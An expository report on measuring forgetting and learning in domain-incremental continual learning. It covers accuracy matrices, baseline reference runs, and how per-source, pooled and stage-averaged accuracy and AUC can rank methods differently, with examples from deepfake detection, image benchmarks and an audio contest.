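# Measuring forgetting and learning when a model is trained on one data source after another

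## What happens when a model learns one data source after another

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on a fixed body of data and then use it on data that keep changing. For example, a factory adds a second production line with a different camera, or a classifier built on news articles starts receiving forum posts. The task and the possible answers stay the same, but the inputs look different, and accuracy drops until someone trains the model further. Domain-incremental learning means training one model on a sequence of data sources that share the same labels, usually without access to the data of earlier sources. It belongs to continual learning, the study of how to train models on data that arrive over time. Its main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on earlier sources caused by training on later ones.

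Deepfake detection is a good example, because new generators, the programs that make the fakes, appear every year. A detector takes an image of a face and labels it real or fake. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on 11 sets of images, each with fakes from a different generator or collection, in the order the sets became public between January 2019 and September 2023. When they trained only on the new set at each step, the detector's average accuracy over everything it had trained on so far fell to 46.6% by the fifth set, slightly worse than random guessing, and recovered only modestly afterwards. When they trained on all the earlier images plus the new ones at each step, accuracy stayed close to 99% throughout.

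Accuracy on some sources was much lower than the average. After training on the tenth set, the first detector correctly labelled only 13.98% of the test images from the third, Celeb-DF. That test set holds 4,762 real and 30,842 fake faces, so labelling every image real would give 13.4% accuracy. The detector must therefore have labelled more than 80% of the Celeb-DF fakes as real, although it had learned to recognise them seven sets earlier.

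The obvious remedy is to keep all the data and retrain, and many companies do this. But it takes storage and computing time, and privacy rules may forbid it. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) simulated seven years of updates to small detectors and found updating about 155 times faster than full retraining. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image, so 0.5 means guessing. For one network, MobileNetV4, full retraining reached 0.871, while plain updating on ten batches of new data a month reached 0.607.

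### Three settings that look alike

In this report, a source is a body of data with its own input distribution, which researchers call a "task", "domain" or "context". A stage is training on one source. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) sorts such experiments by what information comes with a test item. Its example is Split MNIST, in which a model learns the ten handwritten digits in five pairs, one pair at a time.

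In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with its pair number, and the model only has to choose between the two digits in that pair. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not get the pair number and has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. Since the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, this means deciding whether the digit is even or odd, and all five pairs share the same two labels. In class-incremental learning, the model has to name the digit without the pair number. Each stage therefore adds two new labels, and the model must distinguish digits that never appeared together in training. If X is the set of inputs, C the set of sources and Y the set of labels within a source, the model learns a function from X × C to Y in task-incremental learning, from X to Y in domain-incremental learning, and from X to C × Y in class-incremental learning.

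The three settings differ greatly in difficulty. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) ran the same methods on Split MNIST in all three. Plain sequential training reached an average accuracy of 84.3% in the task-incremental setting, 60.1% in the domain-incremental setting and 19.9% in the class-incremental setting. The last figure is about what a model would score if it recognised only the final pair of digits. A task-incremental system can avoid forgetting altogether by keeping a separate network for each source, because each test item comes with its source identified. A domain-incremental system can't be sure of avoiding forgetting this way, because it would have to guess the source and could guess wrong.

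Data sources can share the same labels but have them in different proportions. *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the distribution of a source into p(y), how common each label is, and p(x|y), what the inputs with that label look like. Most research varies only p(x|y). Both change in the deepfake sequence of Das and colleagues, where real faces make up 13% of the test images for Celeb-DF and 96% of those for Palette, the seventh generator.

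### Why new training overwrites old ability

Whatever a neural network has learned sits in one set of numbers, its weights. In each training step the program measures the error, or loss, on a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Write θ for the weights, A(θ) for the loss on the old source and B(θ) for the loss on the new one. During the second stage every step has the form

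θ ← θ − η∇B(θ),

where η is the step size. The old loss A appears nowhere in it. To a first approximation the step changes A by −η(∇A · ∇B). If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the old source benefits from the new training. If they point against each other, the loss on the old source goes up.

When the second stage begins, the first has just brought the weights to a point θ* where ∇A is close to zero, so the earliest steps do little harm. The harm builds with distance. Once the weights have moved by d, the old loss is roughly

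A(θ*) + ½ dᵀHd,

where H, the matrix of second derivatives of A at θ*, measures how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. In flat directions the weights can travel far at almost no cost. In steep ones a short move is enough to ruin the old ability, and the gradient of B contains no information about which directions are which.

In the 1980s, some researchers expected forgetting to be mild because they thought many small updates would mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 by training a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then training it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to zero within 15. French attributes this to cliffs in the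 loss surface, where a tiny change in the weights destroys earlier learning.

A lack of room in the network does not cause the forgetting. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn both bodies of data if their examples are mixed during training. For example, the detector of Das and colleagues used one architecture and scored close to 99% on all 11 sets when the old images stayed in the training data.

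In a modern image-classification model, the overwriting happens in two places. Most of the network turns an image into a list of features, and a final layer, called the classifier, turns those features into a label. *Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that trains on photographs and then on quick sketches. Its features shift towards what matters in sketches, the final layer adjusts to the shifted features, and both changes make the model worse at classifying photographs.

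### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the ability to keep what a model has learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn something new. Freezing the weights after the first stage gives perfect stability, since accuracy on the first source cannot change, but it prevents the model from learning from later sources. This is a serious loss for a deepfake detector, because detectors in the simulations of Fontana and colleagues scored an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance, on datasets that had not yet come out, whichever updating method they used. Training freely on each new source is the opposite extreme and produces the collapse that Das and colleagues recorded.

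*A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between stability, the ability to retain what was learned earlier, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, in which too much of either damages the other. When sources are similar, learning one can help with another, and a good method can improve both stability and plasticity. Even with unrestricted training, a network can gradually lose its ability to learn over a long sequence of stages, an effect known as loss of plasticity.

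### How methods try to limit forgetting

Shi and Wang (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory*, state the aim as minimising the total error over all sources, old and new. Computing the error on the old sources requires data that are no longer available, so most methods use a substitute for that error.

One family of methods penalises changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the term (λ/2) Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θ*ₖ)² to the loss on the new source, where Fₖ estimates how much performance on the old sources depends on weight k. This is the curvature term ½ dᵀHd from above with the interactions between weights left out. The constant λ sets the balance between stability and plasticity. Das and colleagues chose 5,000 because smaller values led to more forgetting and a value like 10,000 restricted changes to the weights too much.

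Distillation protects the model's outputs while letting its weights change. In Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a copy of the model is saved before the new training stage. The updated model is then trained on the new images both to fit their labels and to reproduce the copy's predicted probabilities. LwF needs no old data, but it compares the two models only on the new images.

Replay mixes examples from earlier sources into the new training data. The examples may be a small stored sample or the output of a generative model trained to imitate the old data.

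The remaining family of methods gives each source its own parts and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Usually a large pre-trained network stays frozen, and each source gets its own prompts (learned vectors that join the input), adapters (small trainable layers inside the network) or normalisation layers (which rescale the signals passing between layers). The source of a test item is unknown, so the system must choose which parts to use, often by finding the source whose training images look most similar. SOYO, a method of this kind, picked the right generator's prompt for only about half of the test images in some skin-tone groups that Das and colleagues examined, but its final average accuracy was about 93%. A wrong prompt can still produce a right answer because all sources share the same labels. Li and colleagues found that separate prompts led to less forgetting of classes with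 plenty of examples, but that with a pool of prompts shared by all sources, performance on classes with few examples improved as later sources arrived.

Nearly every comparison of these methods includes two baselines. Naive fine-tuning trains on each source in turn and does nothing to prevent forgetting, while joint training uses the data of all sources together and serves as a practical upper reference. On Split MNIST in its domain-incremental form, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured 60.1% for naive fine-tuning and 98.6% for joint training. EWC reached 63.0%, LwF 71.2%, and replay with 100 stored images per class 93.8%. EWC also did little better than naive fine-tuning on the 11 deepfake sets, where two replay methods ended at about 88%. But on MobileNetV4, Fontana and colleagues got a higher final AUC from EWC than from simple replay at all three data volumes they tried, for instance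 0.733 against 0.681 at the smallest.

### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly test on a handful of public image collections, which differ in how many sources they contain and in what separates one source from the next. Evaluators record the results in an accuracy matrix, where R(i,j) is the accuracy on source j after stage i.

| Benchmark | What changes from source to source | Sources |
|---|---|---|
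| Office-Home | Style of picture: art, clip art, product shots, photographs | 4 |
| CDDB-Hard | Origin of the deepfakes | 5 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture, from photographs to quick sketches | 6 |
| CORe50 | Recording session: background and lighting around the same 50 objects | 11 |
| ImageNet-R | Kind of rendition, such as paintings, toys or tattoos | 15 |
| ImageNet-C | Kind of image damage, such as blur, noise or fog | 15 |
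| ImageNet-Mix | The sources of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C combined | 30 |

The usual CORe50 protocol trains on eight of the dataset's sessions and tests on the other three. Its scores therefore measure how well a model handles unfamiliar sessions, and do not directly measure how much it has forgotten about the sessions it trained on.

Few of these collections have a natural order. A model could learn clip art before photographs or after them, for example, so the experimenter picks the sequence. Deepfakes can be ordered by release date, but Das and colleagues note that the benchmark behind CDDB-Hard orders its generators by how complex they seem. Like Fontana and colleagues, they used release dates instead, because a detector in use would encounter the fakes in that order.

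## Recording the results: the accuracy matrix and the reference models

To measure what a model forgot during training, an evaluator needs its test scores from before the forgetting occurred. Training on the third source overwrites the model that existed after the second, so the evaluator has to test that earlier model before training continues or save a copy of it.

Most later work builds on a procedure from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. The evaluator fixes the order of the T sources and gives each source its own test set, which is never used in training. After the model finishes training on each source, the evaluator tests it on all T sources, including those it has not yet trained on, and records the T accuracies as a row. The rows form the accuracy matrix, a T × T table in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on source j after training on source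 i. Each column shows how accuracy on one source changes over the course of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also include a row at the top with the untrained network's scores.

Each source also needs a validation set, a second held-out portion for choosing settings such as the learning rate, so that the test set is not used for this. The rule against using earlier data applies to training, so the evaluator normally keeps the old test sets. If privacy law requires deleting those too, their columns in the matrix have no entries after the deletion.

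### Two invented methods with the same average

Suppose a model learns to sort images into ten classes from three sources, A, B and C, in that order. Guessing gives 10% accuracy. Two training methods, P and S, produce the following invented accuracies, in per cent.

| Method P, after training on | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| A, then B | 80 | 88 | 62 |
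| A, then B, then C | 66 | 78 | 90 |

| Method S, after training on | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| A, then B | 89 | 74 | 57 |
| A, then B, then C | 88 | 74 | 72 |

The joint reference, a model from joint training, scores 91 on A, 89 on B and 91 on C.

The diagonal entries, R(1,1), R(2,2) and R(3,3), are the model's accuracies on each source right after training on it. For method P they are 90, 88 and 90, each within a point of the joint reference. For method S they are 90, 74 and 72.

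Entries below the diagonal are accuracies on earlier sources, measured after training on later ones. Under method P, accuracy on A fell from 90 to 80 and then to 66, and accuracy on B fell from 88 to 78. Under method S, accuracy on A fell by only two points and accuracy on B stayed at 74.

Entries above the diagonal are scores on sources the model has not yet trained on. After training on A alone, both models scored 60 on B and 55 on C, far above chance, so part of what they learned from A carried over. Training on B then raised accuracy on C to 62 under method P but only to 57 under method S.

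Method P learned every new source almost as well as possible but forgot a good deal of the old ones, while method S forgot almost nothing but never learned B or C properly. Both still finish with a per-source average of 78.0.

### Reading more than the last row

Many papers publish only the last row of the matrix, or only its average, which leaves out how each method reached its final accuracy. In the example, methods P and S finish with similar accuracies on source B, 78 and 74, but P had reached 88 and lost ten points, whereas S never got past 74. Method P therefore needs better protection for old knowledge, while method S needs more freedom to change.

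Competition results often include only the last row of the accuracy matrix. Entrants in DCASE's *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Audio Classification*, a 2026 contest, received a model already trained on one source of sound recordings and had to teach it two more in turn. DCASE gives the winner's final accuracies on the three sources as 87.07%, 81.45% and 70.34%, and the runner-up's as 91.71%, 79.74% and 62.42%. The last figure in each row is also on the diagonal, because no training followed the third source, so the winner learned that source better. For the second source, the row doesn't show whether the runner-up's accuracy was 79.74% from the start or had fallen from a higher level. Entrants had to submit a saved copy of the model from each new stage, so the organisers could still fill in the missing rows.

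*Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification* (Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues, 2026) gives a small matrix for the organisers' own baseline system. Accuracy on the second source was 58.6% after the second stage and 59.0% after the third, with no forgetting. Accuracy on the third source was only 46.1%. The table has stages as columns and sources as rows, the reverse of the layout above, and a reader who mixes up the two will misread forgetting as learning.

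Readers can't work out the missing rows from the training order either. Kong, Oh and Shin (2026), in *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning*, fine-tuned a pre-trained image model on the six sources of DomainNet and found that the amount of forgetting differed widely between sources and did not simply follow their order. Accuracy on an old source can even recover without further training on that source. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. Accuracy on the first version was 78.4% after its own stage, 52.5% after the fourth and 62.7% after the fifth.

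Many researchers leave the upper part of the matrix empty. Wang and colleagues define the matrix only for sources the model has already trained on, as does *Restoring Without Forgetting* (2026), which studies repairing damaged images and records image-quality scores instead of accuracies. This avoids almost half the tests. With the 100 sources in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), the whole matrix takes 10,000 tests, and the diagonal and the part below it take 5,050. *Can You Hear, Localize, and Segment Continually?* (2026) uses the entries just above the diagonal to measure how well a model handles a source before training on it. In a working system, those entries cannot be filled in at first, because the next camera has not taken any pictures yet. But an evaluator who has a saved model from every stage can test the old copies once the new data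 arrive.

Even a complete matrix misses changes within a stage if the model is tested only at the end of each stage. Accuracy on old sources can drop sharply just after training switches to a new source and then partly recover. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) therefore also tracks the lowest accuracy on each source. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest adding rows by testing more often, in the extreme case after every training example, so that each column becomes a learning curve. Frequent testing need not take much computation, because 1,000 randomly chosen items per source give results close to those on the full test set.

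The other kind concerns how wrong the wrong answers are. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) gives the example of two models that misclassify the same image. One assigns a probability of 0.48 to the correct class and 0.49 to a wrong one, while the other assigns 0.05 to the correct class and 0.70 to a wrong one. The first model has nearly kept the knowledge that the second has lost, but both add one error to the matrix. Saving the predicted probabilities for every test item is easy and lets an evaluator distinguish the two cases later.

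### Building the test sets

The entries in the matrix are only as reliable as the test sets used to compute them. If a test set contains near-copies of training items, a model can score well by remembering particular items, and its accuracy is then a poor measure of how well it handles new data from the same source.

The usual test set of CORe50, a collection of images of 50 household objects, carries much less independent information than its 45,000 images suggest. Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017), in *CORe50*, filmed each object once in each of 11 sessions, for 15 seconds at 20 frames per second. This gives about 300 images per object per session, with neighbouring images a twentieth of a second apart, so the test set amounts to about 150 short videos. *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (2019) kept only one test frame per second and got almost the same accuracy.

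Lomonaco and Maltoni avoided this by holding out whole sessions for testing. They chose sessions 3, 7 and 10 to match the other eight in difficulty, including the mix of indoor and outdoor recordings. This rules out near-copies, but the same test set is used after every stage, so the evaluator gets one accuracy per stage and no columns for the individual training sessions.

Kong and colleagues wanted a column for every session, so they divided the images of each object in each session into training, validation and test portions of about 8:1:1. This splits individual videos, so test frames are right next to training frames unless each portion is a continuous stretch of the video. Seven of the nine methods they compared ended between 98.2% and 99.7%, a range too narrow to distinguish them well. CODA-Prompt, a method that gives a frozen model learned prompts, reached 99.1% on this split, against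 81.4% in the experiments of Li and colleagues, who tested on three unfamiliar sessions. Li and colleagues also used a different pre-trained model and deliberately uneven training data, so the test set is not the only reason for the gap. They describe their three test sessions as outdoor recordings, whereas Lomonaco and Maltoni selected a mix of indoor and outdoor sessions, so papers that report results on CORe50 may not all use the same test set.

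An evaluator can use both kinds of test, for example by holding out a continuous stretch at the end of every training video, with a gap of a second or two before it, and filling the matrix from those stretches. The three unfamiliar sessions then go into a separate column for new conditions.

The mix of classes in a test set also affects accuracy. In the deepfake sequence, a detector that had learned nothing and called every image fake would score 86.6% on the Celeb-DF test set, which is mostly fake, and about 4% on Palette's, which is mostly real. Li and colleagues avoid this on Office-Home and DomainNet by keeping the natural class mix in training and building test sets with equal numbers per class. DCASE keeps all the recordings and averages the per-class accuracies, and by that measure the detector would score exactly 50% on both sources. The natural mix is still right for estimating how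 many mistakes a system will make in use. An evaluator who records per-class accuracy for every entry of the matrix can work out both the balanced and the natural-mix accuracy.

Sources that have the same list of labels may not all have test data for every label. According to *DIL-DCASE26-Dev* (2026), the description of the contest's development data, the second source has no recordings of crying babies or ringing telephones, and the third has none of knocking. The baseline's 58.6% on the second source is therefore an average over eight classes, and its 46.1% on the third is an average over nine.

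Some benchmarks have no validation set. Kong and colleagues note that researchers usually test on the validation folder of CDDB-Hard, the deepfake collection, so any data for choosing settings has to come from the training images. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* tests on the training items. That suits a study of whether a model still remembers specific answers, but the scores cannot be compared with scores on held-out items.

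### The reference runs

An accuracy of 74% may be excellent on one source and poor on another, so an evaluator needs other models to compare it with.

Naive fine-tuning shows how much forgetting the sequence causes. If the naively fine-tuned model forgets little, the benchmark can't show much about how well other methods reduce forgetting. On CORe50, Lomonaco and Maltoni found only a modest gap in accuracy between naive fine-tuning and retraining on all the sessions so far, provided they carefully tuned the learning rate and the number of training steps.

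Joint training shows how hard each source is for the network. In the invented example, the joint reference scored 89 on B, so B's difficulty does not explain method S's score of 74. On CORe50, the better of Lomonaco and Maltoni's two networks, trained on all eight sessions together, classified only 69.08% of the images from the unfamiliar sessions correctly, so a score of 65% there would not indicate heavy forgetting. *ProDER* (2025), a study of fault prediction in electricity grids, treats joint training as the ideal upper bound and reports each method's distance from it.

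The joint model's accuracy is not a strict upper bound. Lomonaco and Maltoni call it a "target" because a clever sequential method could in principle beat it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method did so on digits rotated by a different angle in each source. The method stores some old examples and avoids updates that would raise the error on them. After one pass through the data, it reached 86% and joint training reached 83%. With five passes both reached 89%, so the joint model had probably been undertrained after one pass. Joint and sequential runs therefore need the same starting weights and a comparable amount of training.

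Training a separate model on each source shows how learnable that source is on its own. Comparing that model's accuracy with the diagonal shows whether earlier training helped or hindered the main model on the new source. For this comparison, the separate models must be as large as the main one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each separate model a twentieth of the main network's hidden units, to keep the total size equal across 20 sources, which left five units per layer. On the first scrambled version of the digits, the small model reached 18.2% accuracy, against 78.4% for the full network. Their setup is a fair test of ways of using a fixed amount of memory, but it can't show how learnable each source is.

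In a related run, the model is given the source of each test item. The DCASE baseline has separate normalisation layers for each source and must guess which ones to use. When Casciotti and colleagues supplied the correct layers, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 70.6% on the second source and from 46.1% to 56.9% on the third. Wrong guesses about the source therefore caused part of the baseline's error, which the accuracy matrix alone would not have shown.

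The frozen starting model matters whenever a method builds on a large pre-trained network, because that network may already account for much of the method's accuracy. SimpleCIL leaves the network unchanged, averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a test image to the class with the nearest average. Zhou and colleagues compared it with naive fine-tuning and their own method, DUCT, starting all three from the same pre-trained network. The table gives final accuracies in per cent, averaged over five source orders, next to the accuracy of guessing uniformly among the labels.

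| Benchmark | Even guessing | Frozen model (SimpleCIL) | Naive fine-tuning | DUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 1.5 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 86.9 |
| DomainNet | 0.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| CORe50 | 2.0 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 94.5 |
| CDDB-Hard | 50.0 | 63.4 | 50.1 | 85.1 |

On DomainNet and CDDB-Hard, naive fine-tuning gave worse results than leaving the model frozen. Some published methods also did worse than the frozen model. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, MEMO stores ten old images per class and ended at 63.1%, while the frozen model scored 75.7%.

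The lowest reference level is chance. Guessing uniformly among K labels gives an expected accuracy of 1/K whatever the class mix, but always choosing the most common label can score much higher on an uneven test set, as the 86.6% on Celeb-DF shows. An evaluator should record both. An untrained network can also score above or below chance. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report that their network's accuracy before training ranged from 5.2% to 13.9% on the 20 scrambled versions, where uniform guessing among ten digits would give 10%. An entry above the diagonal that beats chance by two or three points may therefore not be a result of learning.

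## Averaging over sources: equal weights, pooled items and averages over stages

Most papers reduce the accuracy matrix to a single number before comparing methods, commonly in one of three ways. These can rank the same two methods differently.

The final per-source average is the mean of the last row of the matrix:

A = (1/T) Σⱼ R(T,j).

Each source counts equally in the average, however many test items it has. The average estimates how often the finished model is right when the next item is equally likely to come from any source.

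Pooled accuracy is the share of correct answers when the evaluator puts the test items of all sources together. If source j has nⱼ test items and N is the total, the finished model gets nⱼ · R(T,j) of source j's items right, so

A_pooled = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) · R(T,j).

Pooled accuracy is therefore also an average over sources, with each source weighted by its share of the test items. It predicts accuracy in use only if the model then receives data from the sources in the same proportions as the test items.

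The average over stages uses the earlier rows as well. After each stage i, the evaluator takes the mean accuracy on the i sources trained on so far, and at the end takes the mean of these T numbers:

A_stages = (1/T) Σᵢ (1/i) · [R(i,1) + … + R(i,i)].

This estimates how well the system worked over the whole sequence, assuming that each version of the model was used for the same length of time and only on data from sources it had already been trained on.

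### The three averages in the running example

After the last stage, method P scores 66, 78 and 90 on sources A, B and C, and method S scores 88, 74 and 72. If A has 8,000 test items and B and C have 1,000 each, pooled accuracy for P is 0.8 × 66 + 0.1 × 78 + 0.1 × 90 = 69.6. The table also gives the result when C has 8,000 items and A and B have 1,000 each.

| Measure | Method P | Method S |
|---|---|---|
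| Final per-source average | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Pooled accuracy, A has 8,000 items | 69.6 | 85.0 |
| Pooled accuracy, C has 8,000 items | 86.4 | 73.8 |
| Average over stages | 84.0 | 83.2 |

The models are the same in every row. S leads by 15.4 points when most test items come from A, which P has partly forgotten, and P leads by 12.6 points when most come from C, which S never learned well.

Pooled accuracy minus the per-source average equals the covariance between test-set size and accuracy, divided by the mean test-set size. For P with 8,000 items in A, the covariance is −28,000 and the mean size is 3,333, which gives a difference of −8.4 points. Pooled accuracy is higher than the per-source average when the model does better on the sources with larger test sets. The two are equal when all test sets have the same size.

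The averages after each of the three stages are 90, 84 and 78 for P and 90, 81.5 and 78 for S. P has a slightly higher average over stages because it had learned B better by the end of the second stage, although both methods end at 78.

This measure also weights the sources unequally, which is hard to see from its formula. Source A appears in all three stage averages and C only in the last, so accuracy on A makes up 61% of the total weight, accuracy on B 28% and accuracy on C 11%. With six sources, as in DomainNet, the first source gets 41% of the weight and the last under 3%, so the result depends on which source comes first.

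In one of Fontana and colleagues' deepfake simulations, the better of two methods depended on whether they used the final result or the average over stages. Both methods, CLS-ER+EWC and Replay+EWC, combine replay with EWC's penalty on weight changes. With the MobileNetV4 network and 20 batches of new data a month, CLS-ER+EWC had the higher final AUC (0.793 against 0.760), but Replay+EWC had the higher average over stages (0.822 against 0.801). A developer who wants the best final detector would choose CLS-ER+EWC, and one who cares equally about every version along the way would choose Replay+EWC. The evidence for either choice is weak, because the differences are only 0.02 to 0.03 and CLS-ER+EWC led on both measures with 10 and with 50 batches a month.

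### The same reversal in published results

*Language as an Anchor* (Geng, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) reports both the per-source average and pooled accuracy for 13 methods on four benchmarks. All the methods start from the same pre-trained image model and store no old images. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. LAVA is the method the paper proposes.

| Benchmark | Method | Per-source average | Pooled accuracy |
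|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | LAVA | 80.89 | 75.58 |
| ImageNet-R | KA-Prompt | 75.12 | 71.85 |
| ImageNet-R | CPrompt | 74.02 | 75.27 |
| ImageNet-Mix | L2P | 50.34 | 44.31 |
| ImageNet-Mix | LwF | 50.06 | 51.54 |
| ImageNet-C | KA-Prompt | 74.12 | 74.12 |

On ImageNet-R, KA-Prompt scores 1.1 points higher than CPrompt when sources are weighted equally but 3.4 points lower when items are pooled. LAVA's lead over CPrompt falls from 6.9 points to 0.3 with pooling. CPrompt ranks fifth of the 13 methods on the equal-weight average and second on the pooled one. The two rankings are still nearly identical overall, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean the same order). Two averages can therefore agree closely overall and still disagree about the top few methods, which are usually the ones a reader wants to compare.

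These differences arise because the test sets differ in size. *Componential Prompt-Knowledge Alignment for Domain Incremental Learning* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced KA-Prompt, describes the data that Geng and colleagues also used. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in 15 styles, and 30% of each style goes into the test set. The test set therefore has about 9,000 images, an average of 600 per style, but some styles have many more than others. CPrompt's pooled accuracy is higher than its per-source average, so it must do better on the larger styles, while KA-Prompt must do better on the smaller ones.

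On ImageNet-C, where each source is one kind of image damage, the two averages agree to the second decimal for all 13 methods, as they would if all the test sets were the same size. The description of the data supports this explanation, though its wording needs one correction. Xu and colleagues write that each "category" has 7,000 training and 3,000 test images. "Category" would normally mean a class of object, but ImageNet-C has at most 3,750 images per class (50 photographs, each in 15 kinds of damage and five strengths). The 10,000 images must therefore belong to each kind of damage, with 50 photographs from each of 200 classes. Each of the 15 sources then has 3,000 test images and a weight of 1/15 in both averages.

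In ImageNet-Mix, which combines the two benchmarks, the damaged images make up about 45,000 of the 54,000 test images, so they have 83% of the weight in pooled accuracy but 50% in the per-source average. Because the weights differ, the two averages can be used to estimate how L2P and LwF did on each part. If a method's pooled and per-source averages over the styles alone are about the same, L2P scored roughly 59% on the styles and 41% on the damaged images, while LwF scored roughly 48% and 52%. Their per-source averages are nearly the same, although L2P did better on the styles and LwF did better on the damaged images.

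On DomainNet, Xu and colleagues train on the largest source first and the smallest last, and Geng and colleagues use the same order as one of their six. With this order, pooled accuracy gives the most weight to the sources that the model has had the most time to forget. In Geng and colleagues' results, the five methods that forgot most all score two to four points lower when accuracy is pooled over items than when it is averaged over sources, while LAVA scores 1.3 points higher.

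Papers also use the same name for different measures. Geng and colleagues use "Average Accuracy" for pooled accuracy and "Average Task Accuracy" for the per-source average, but Xu and colleagues use "average accuracy" for the per-source average. A reader who copies a column from each paper into one table may be comparing two different measures, so it is safer to check the formulas.

Both papers also average each method's results over the four benchmarks. ImageNet-Mix consists of the sources of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, so this average counts those 30 sources twice and DomainNet's six sources once.

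### Averages of AUC

Deepfake researchers often report AUC because the mix of fakes and real images in the test set doesn't affect it, as it only compares fakes with real images in pairs. When a model is trained on a sequence of sources, they usually calculate AUC on each source and take the mean. For example, Fontana and colleagues average over all the datasets released so far.

The AUC of a source depends only on the order of the scores within that source. Every source can therefore have a perfect AUC even when each needs a different threshold to separate its real and fake images. A detector in use normally has a single threshold, because it doesn't know which source an image comes from.

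Suppose a detector scores the two real images in one source 0.1 and 0.3 and the two fakes 0.4 and 0.6. In another source, it scores the real images 0.5 and 0.7 and the fakes 0.8 and 0.9. Each source has an AUC of 1.0, so the per-source average is also 1.0. Pooling the images gives 16 pairs of one fake and one real image, and the fake has the lower score in three of them: 0.4 against 0.5, 0.4 against 0.7 and 0.6 against 0.7. The pooled AUC is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81. No single threshold classifies more than six of the eight images correctly.

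Two AUCs of 1.0 average to 1.0 under any weights, so the choice of weights cannot explain the pooled AUC of 0.81. The pooled AUC also averages over pairs that compare fakes from one source with real images from another, which the per-source average leaves out. In the example, three of the four pairs have an AUC of 1, but the fakes of the first source have an AUC of only 1/4 against the real images of the second.

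Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in real detectors in *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World*. They trained each detector on four datasets together, so forgetting played no part. One of the best, Effort, correctly labelled 98.5% of the fakes in Celeb-DF but only 52.1% of the real images. On WildDeepfake it did better on real images (88.2%) than on fakes (65.5%). A lower threshold would catch more fakes on WildDeepfake but would also mislabel even more real Celeb-DF images. Cheng and colleagues therefore calculate a pooled AUC, which was 0.895 for Effort. Their main comparison doesn't include the AUC of each dataset, so readers can't tell how much of the error comes from differences in scores between sources and how much from real and fake images that the detector can't separate at all.

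A pooled AUC can also overstate performance. A detector that only recognises the source could give every image from the mostly fake Celeb-DF a score of 1 and every image from the mostly real Palette a score of 0. It can't tell real from fake within either source, so its AUC on each is 0.5. But with equally large test sets and the class mixes in Das and colleagues' sequence, its pooled AUC would be about 0.92.

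An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting per-source AUC together with accuracy at one threshold for all sources. *FairReL* (2026), a study of fairness in deepfake detection, measures false alarms this way. It sets the threshold at the score that catches 90% of the fakes in held-out images from the training collection and applies that threshold to every other dataset. When a model is trained on a sequence of sources, the evaluator can choose a new threshold after each stage, as long as the choice uses only data the system would still have at that point.

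### Which scores can be averaged

Other scores besides AUC are also hard to average. Researchers who test programs for detecting motion in videos often calculate several scores for each video, then average each score separately across the videos. Piérard and Van Droogenbroeck (2020) argue in *Summarizing the performances of a background subtraction algorithm measured on several videos* that this has no theoretical justification and breaks the mathematical relations between the scores.

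*Multi-domain performance analysis with scores tailored to user preferences* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) proposes averaging the outcomes first and calculating the scores afterwards, and works out what this means for a wide range of scores. For a yes-or-no task such as deepfake detection, the performance on source d is a table Pₔ with the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The evaluator gives each source a weight λₔ, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the tables into P̄ = Σ λₔPₔ. This is the performance on a stream of items in which source d supplies a share λₔ.

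Accuracy is the average of a fixed value per outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any score of this kind, the score of the combined table is the weighted mean of the scores on the separate sources, with the same weights λₔ. The per-source average and pooled accuracy are both weighted means of this kind and differ only in their choice of λₔ.

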